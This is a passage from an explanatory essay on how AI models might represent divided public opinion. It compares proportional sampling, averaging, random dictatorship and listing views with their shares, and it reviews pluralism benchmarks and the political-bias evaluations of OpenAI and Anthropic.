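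The choice of population matters as much as the wording. In the earlier example of paid raters, changing the target population alone doubled the share who disagreed with a policy. An assistant with users in many countries could draw from the opinions of the whole world or of each user's country.

Current models don't do the latter reliably. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 combinations of language and country. Telling the models which country the user came from moved their answers by 0.15 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the answers came at most 0.04 closer to that country's opinions, and one model's answers moved slightly further away.

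### Fairness to the public and to each user

Proportional representation is widely seen as a fair way to fill a parliament. Members from every party sit in the same chamber, so they can answer each other and the public can hear all of them. An assistant that answers in proportion to public opinion is more like a parliament that sends each citizen to one randomly chosen member, because each user hears only one of the public's views.

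In the running example, where opinion is split (0.40, 0.10, 0, 0.10, 0.40), an assistant that answered in proportion to the public would give half of its users a view from the side opposite theirs. Someone who asked twice would get a different answer 66% of the time. The assistant could therefore look arbitrary in each conversation even if its answers were fair overall.

Picking a view at random in proportion to a poll would also mislead users, who would naturally take the reply as the assistant's considered judgment. The assistant could explain how it had picked the view, but if it knows the poll results, it could give the user those instead.

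Wu and Bodhwani similarly point out that matching a population's distribution doesn't guarantee an appropriate response for any particular user.

### Drawing one citizen at random

Answering in proportion to the public closely resembles random dictatorship, a rule from social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions. The rule picks one member of the population at random and adopts that person's preference for everyone. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) compared it with averaging people's moral preferences.

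They were responding to a proposal based on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. The proposal represents each person's preferences as a vector, with one weight for each feature of an outcome, and averages the vectors. The car then picks the outcome that scores highest under the average.

Feffer and colleagues consider two groups whose members all agree among themselves. If the minority is a share α of the population, the average points in the direction of

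α × (minority's vector) + (1 − α) × (majority's vector).

They assume that the differences between the car's options are equally likely to point in any direction. The minority's share of wins, among the cases where the groups disagree, is then the angle between the average and the majority's vector divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. For a minority of 40%, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Choices on which they agree | Disputes the minority wins |
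|---|---|---|
| Close to 0° | Nearly all | 40% |
| 90° | 1 in 2 | 37% |
| 150° | 1 in 6 | 26% |
| 170° | 1 in 18 | 11% |

Averaging therefore gives the minority less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. The minority does even worse if people exaggerate, because the majority can always find a report that moves the average onto its true preferences, whatever the minority reports. In any stable outcome where each group has one best report, the majority wins every dispute. Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean removes the incentive to lie, but then the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

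Random dictatorship gives a 40% minority a 40% chance of deciding. It also gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences, because a person's report matters only if the lottery picks them. Critics object that it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else's preferences. Feffer and colleagues cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser's doubts about using it for "momentous social decisions," and suggest that the ethics of self-driving cars may involve such a decision.

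When an assistant draws a new view for each user, chance matters less overall because the shares of each view even out over many conversations. But its views are less consistent than a single citizen's. If it draws separately for each question, a user could hear one person's view on taxes, another's on immigration and a third's on abortion, like the coin-tossing public described earlier. Permanently assigning each user one citizen would make the views consistent, but it would also give many users a committed partisan as their assistant.

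The more basic difference is that the car has to do one thing. A lottery is a reasonable way to share something that can't be divided, but a written reply can include several views.

### One question under four policies

Wu and Bodhwani use the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their hypothetical public, 50% want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current car access. The table compares four ways an assistant could answer.

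| Policy | What a user reads | Users who find their own view in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Average view | Expand, with exemptions | 30% |
| Proportional draw | One of the three views | 38% |
| All reasonable views with their shares | All three views, with 50%, 30% and 20% | 100% |
| Declining to take a side | An offer to explain the issue, with no view stated | 0% |

We can find the average by scoring keeping the current access as 0, expanding with exemptions as 1 and expanding broadly as 2. The mean is 1.3, which is closest to expanding with exemptions. Some people hold that view, unlike the average in the running example. Either way, an assistant that always gives the average presents a compromise as if the disagreement were settled.

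If the public splits 50%, 30% and 20% among three views, an assistant that picks its answers at random in those proportions gives 38% of users their own view (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), fewer than the 50% who would get it if the assistant always gave the most popular view.

Listing each view with the share of people who hold it reduces the risk of false balance, in which a fringe view looks as well supported as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support or certainty for each answer for this reason, though they warn that models of the time struggled to do so. Support and certainty can differ, so on a factual question the assistant also needs to say which view the evidence favours.

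This policy has drawbacks too. Replies become longer, somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and some users may adopt the most popular view. The shares an assistant reports also have to be right, so it should cite a poll if there is one instead of relying on its own estimate.

If no poll exists, asking the model to forecast public opinion seems safer than asking it to speak for the public. In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, three of the four models came closer to the survey when they predicted how a person from a country would answer than when they answered as that person. The prompt made no difference for the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the researchers scored one answer per question in each condition, so the test shows which prompt gave more typical answers, not whether a model can accurately state what share of people would give each answer.

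An assistant that declines to take a side avoids pushing anyone towards a view, but it does little to help people understand the issue unless it also explains the arguments.

Proportional draws make more sense when a reply has room for only one item and several would do. If a million people ask an assistant to name a good charity and it always names the same one, that charity receives far more than its share of the donations. Varying the answer spreads the donations and makes little difference to each user. Proportional draws also make more sense when someone asks for thirty fictional letters to a newspaper about car-free streets, because that user sees the whole range of opinion.

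### From varied answers to varied views in one answer

Training seems to have moved some assistants away from drawing answers proportionally and towards listing several views. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They sampled five replies to each of 434 yes/no questions on controversial topics and used GPT-4 to classify each reply as "yes," "no," "both" or "other."

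The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answers to the same question often conflicted. The chat model mostly answered "both," and did so more consistently. Its replies were about eleven times as long, and the overlap in wording between replies to the same question was 0.36, up from 0.17 for the base model. Measured across answers, training had made the model less diverse, but each answer contained more views.

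Lake and colleagues used a second set of 50 open-ended questions to check whether the chat model had lost anything useful. When a base model's reply contained information missing from the chat model's, GPT-4 usually rated the base model's reply as unhelpful. The researchers found little evidence that training suppressed useful information.

The models are old, and replies that are helpful by GPT-4's standard may leave out some minority views. Answering "both" is also not always an improvement. For example, one of the 434 questions was about whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark.

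In a larger study, *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans directly whether they felt represented by AI models' replies. For three of 60 questions on politics and values, each participant wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well replies from eight models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to group people by viewpoint. A reply covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give the reply an average rating of at least 4, and a model's score is the average share of viewpoints that its replies cover.

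The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 the highest. A reply that covered one viewpoint per question would score 0.169, which implies about six viewpoints per question. The models therefore typically covered just over two. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.687.

This score gives every viewpoint equal weight, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also calculated a version that weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters. On a question about gun control, for example, a reply that covered the 61% who wanted stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position would have an unweighted score of 0.33, because it covers two of six viewpoints, and a weighted score of 0.66. The models averaged 0.48 on the weighted version. Covering only the largest viewpoint on every question would score 0.524, and DeepSeek V3 was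 the only model to score higher than that.

That last comparison is a little unfair to the models, since the baseline counts the largest viewpoint as covered by definition, while a real reply has to satisfy the people who hold it. Each question also had only about 60 participants, so a viewpoint with 5% support would represent about three people. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer assistants may do better.

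A reply can seem neutral without representing many people's views. On 15 political questions, models that covered more viewpoints tended to be the ones people in a separate study had rated as more politically slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality). The comparison included only seven models, so this could easily be chance. Developers still have a reason to care about perceived neutrality. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports on a study in which users saw left-leaning slants in popular models, and a small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers that more users trusted. But if a developer tests only for perceived neutrality, a bland reply that leaves out every minority view could score well.

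Developers can train for coverage directly. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for covering a list of reference perspectives on a situation and for not repeating themselves. The average coverage score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was 27.2 when a prompt asked it for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training without any such prompt. But a model had generated the reference perspectives and people had only reviewed them, so the training rewards agreement with that list. The reward also doesn't depend on how many people hold each view.

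*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' replies with the claims people made in real discussions, and found that the replies covered fewer of those claims after the user had revealed their own belief. An assistant could therefore do well on a benchmark of neutral questions but give a one-sided answer to a user who has stated their view.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

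Neither company's stated policy calls for answering in proportion to public opinion. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins with the principle that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." It lists five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political stance, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side where several are legitimate, and refusing, without a valid reason, to discuss politics.

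By these standards, an assistant that picked one opinion in proportion to public support and stated it as its own would be biased almost every time, even if its answers overall closely matched a poll, because each answer would express a political opinion and usually leave out the others. Always giving the average view would have the same problem, and flatly refusing to discuss the question would also count as bias. Of the four policies in the table, listing the reasonable views fits these standards best. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes a similar aim from OpenAI's rules for its models: "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources."

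OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions, which covered 100 topics from five political angles each. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, and emotionally charged liberal questions caused the most bias. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed signs of political bias, but that figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics. One of OpenAI's own models graded the replies.

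Anthropic wants Claude to avoid volunteering political opinions, make the best case for most viewpoints if asked, and try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. These defaults come from its constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Companies that build products on Claude can change the defaults within limits, for example to create a debating partner that argues for one side.

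Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair covering the same topic from opposing political perspectives. Another model judges whether the two replies are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

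A model can score high on this test without presenting both sides in a typical reply. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its replies, the highest figure among the six models. The rate is low partly because many requests were for one-sided pieces, such as persuasive essays, where the user may want the other side left out.

Even-handedness in this sense requires a model to treat opposing requests equally, whatever share of the public holds each view. That is a sensible standard for helping people write essays, since someone with an unpopular opinion deserves as good an essay as anyone else. But the test doesn't measure how accurately a model describes public opinion. An assistant could get a perfect score and still tell a user that the public is evenly split on a question where 95% of people agree.
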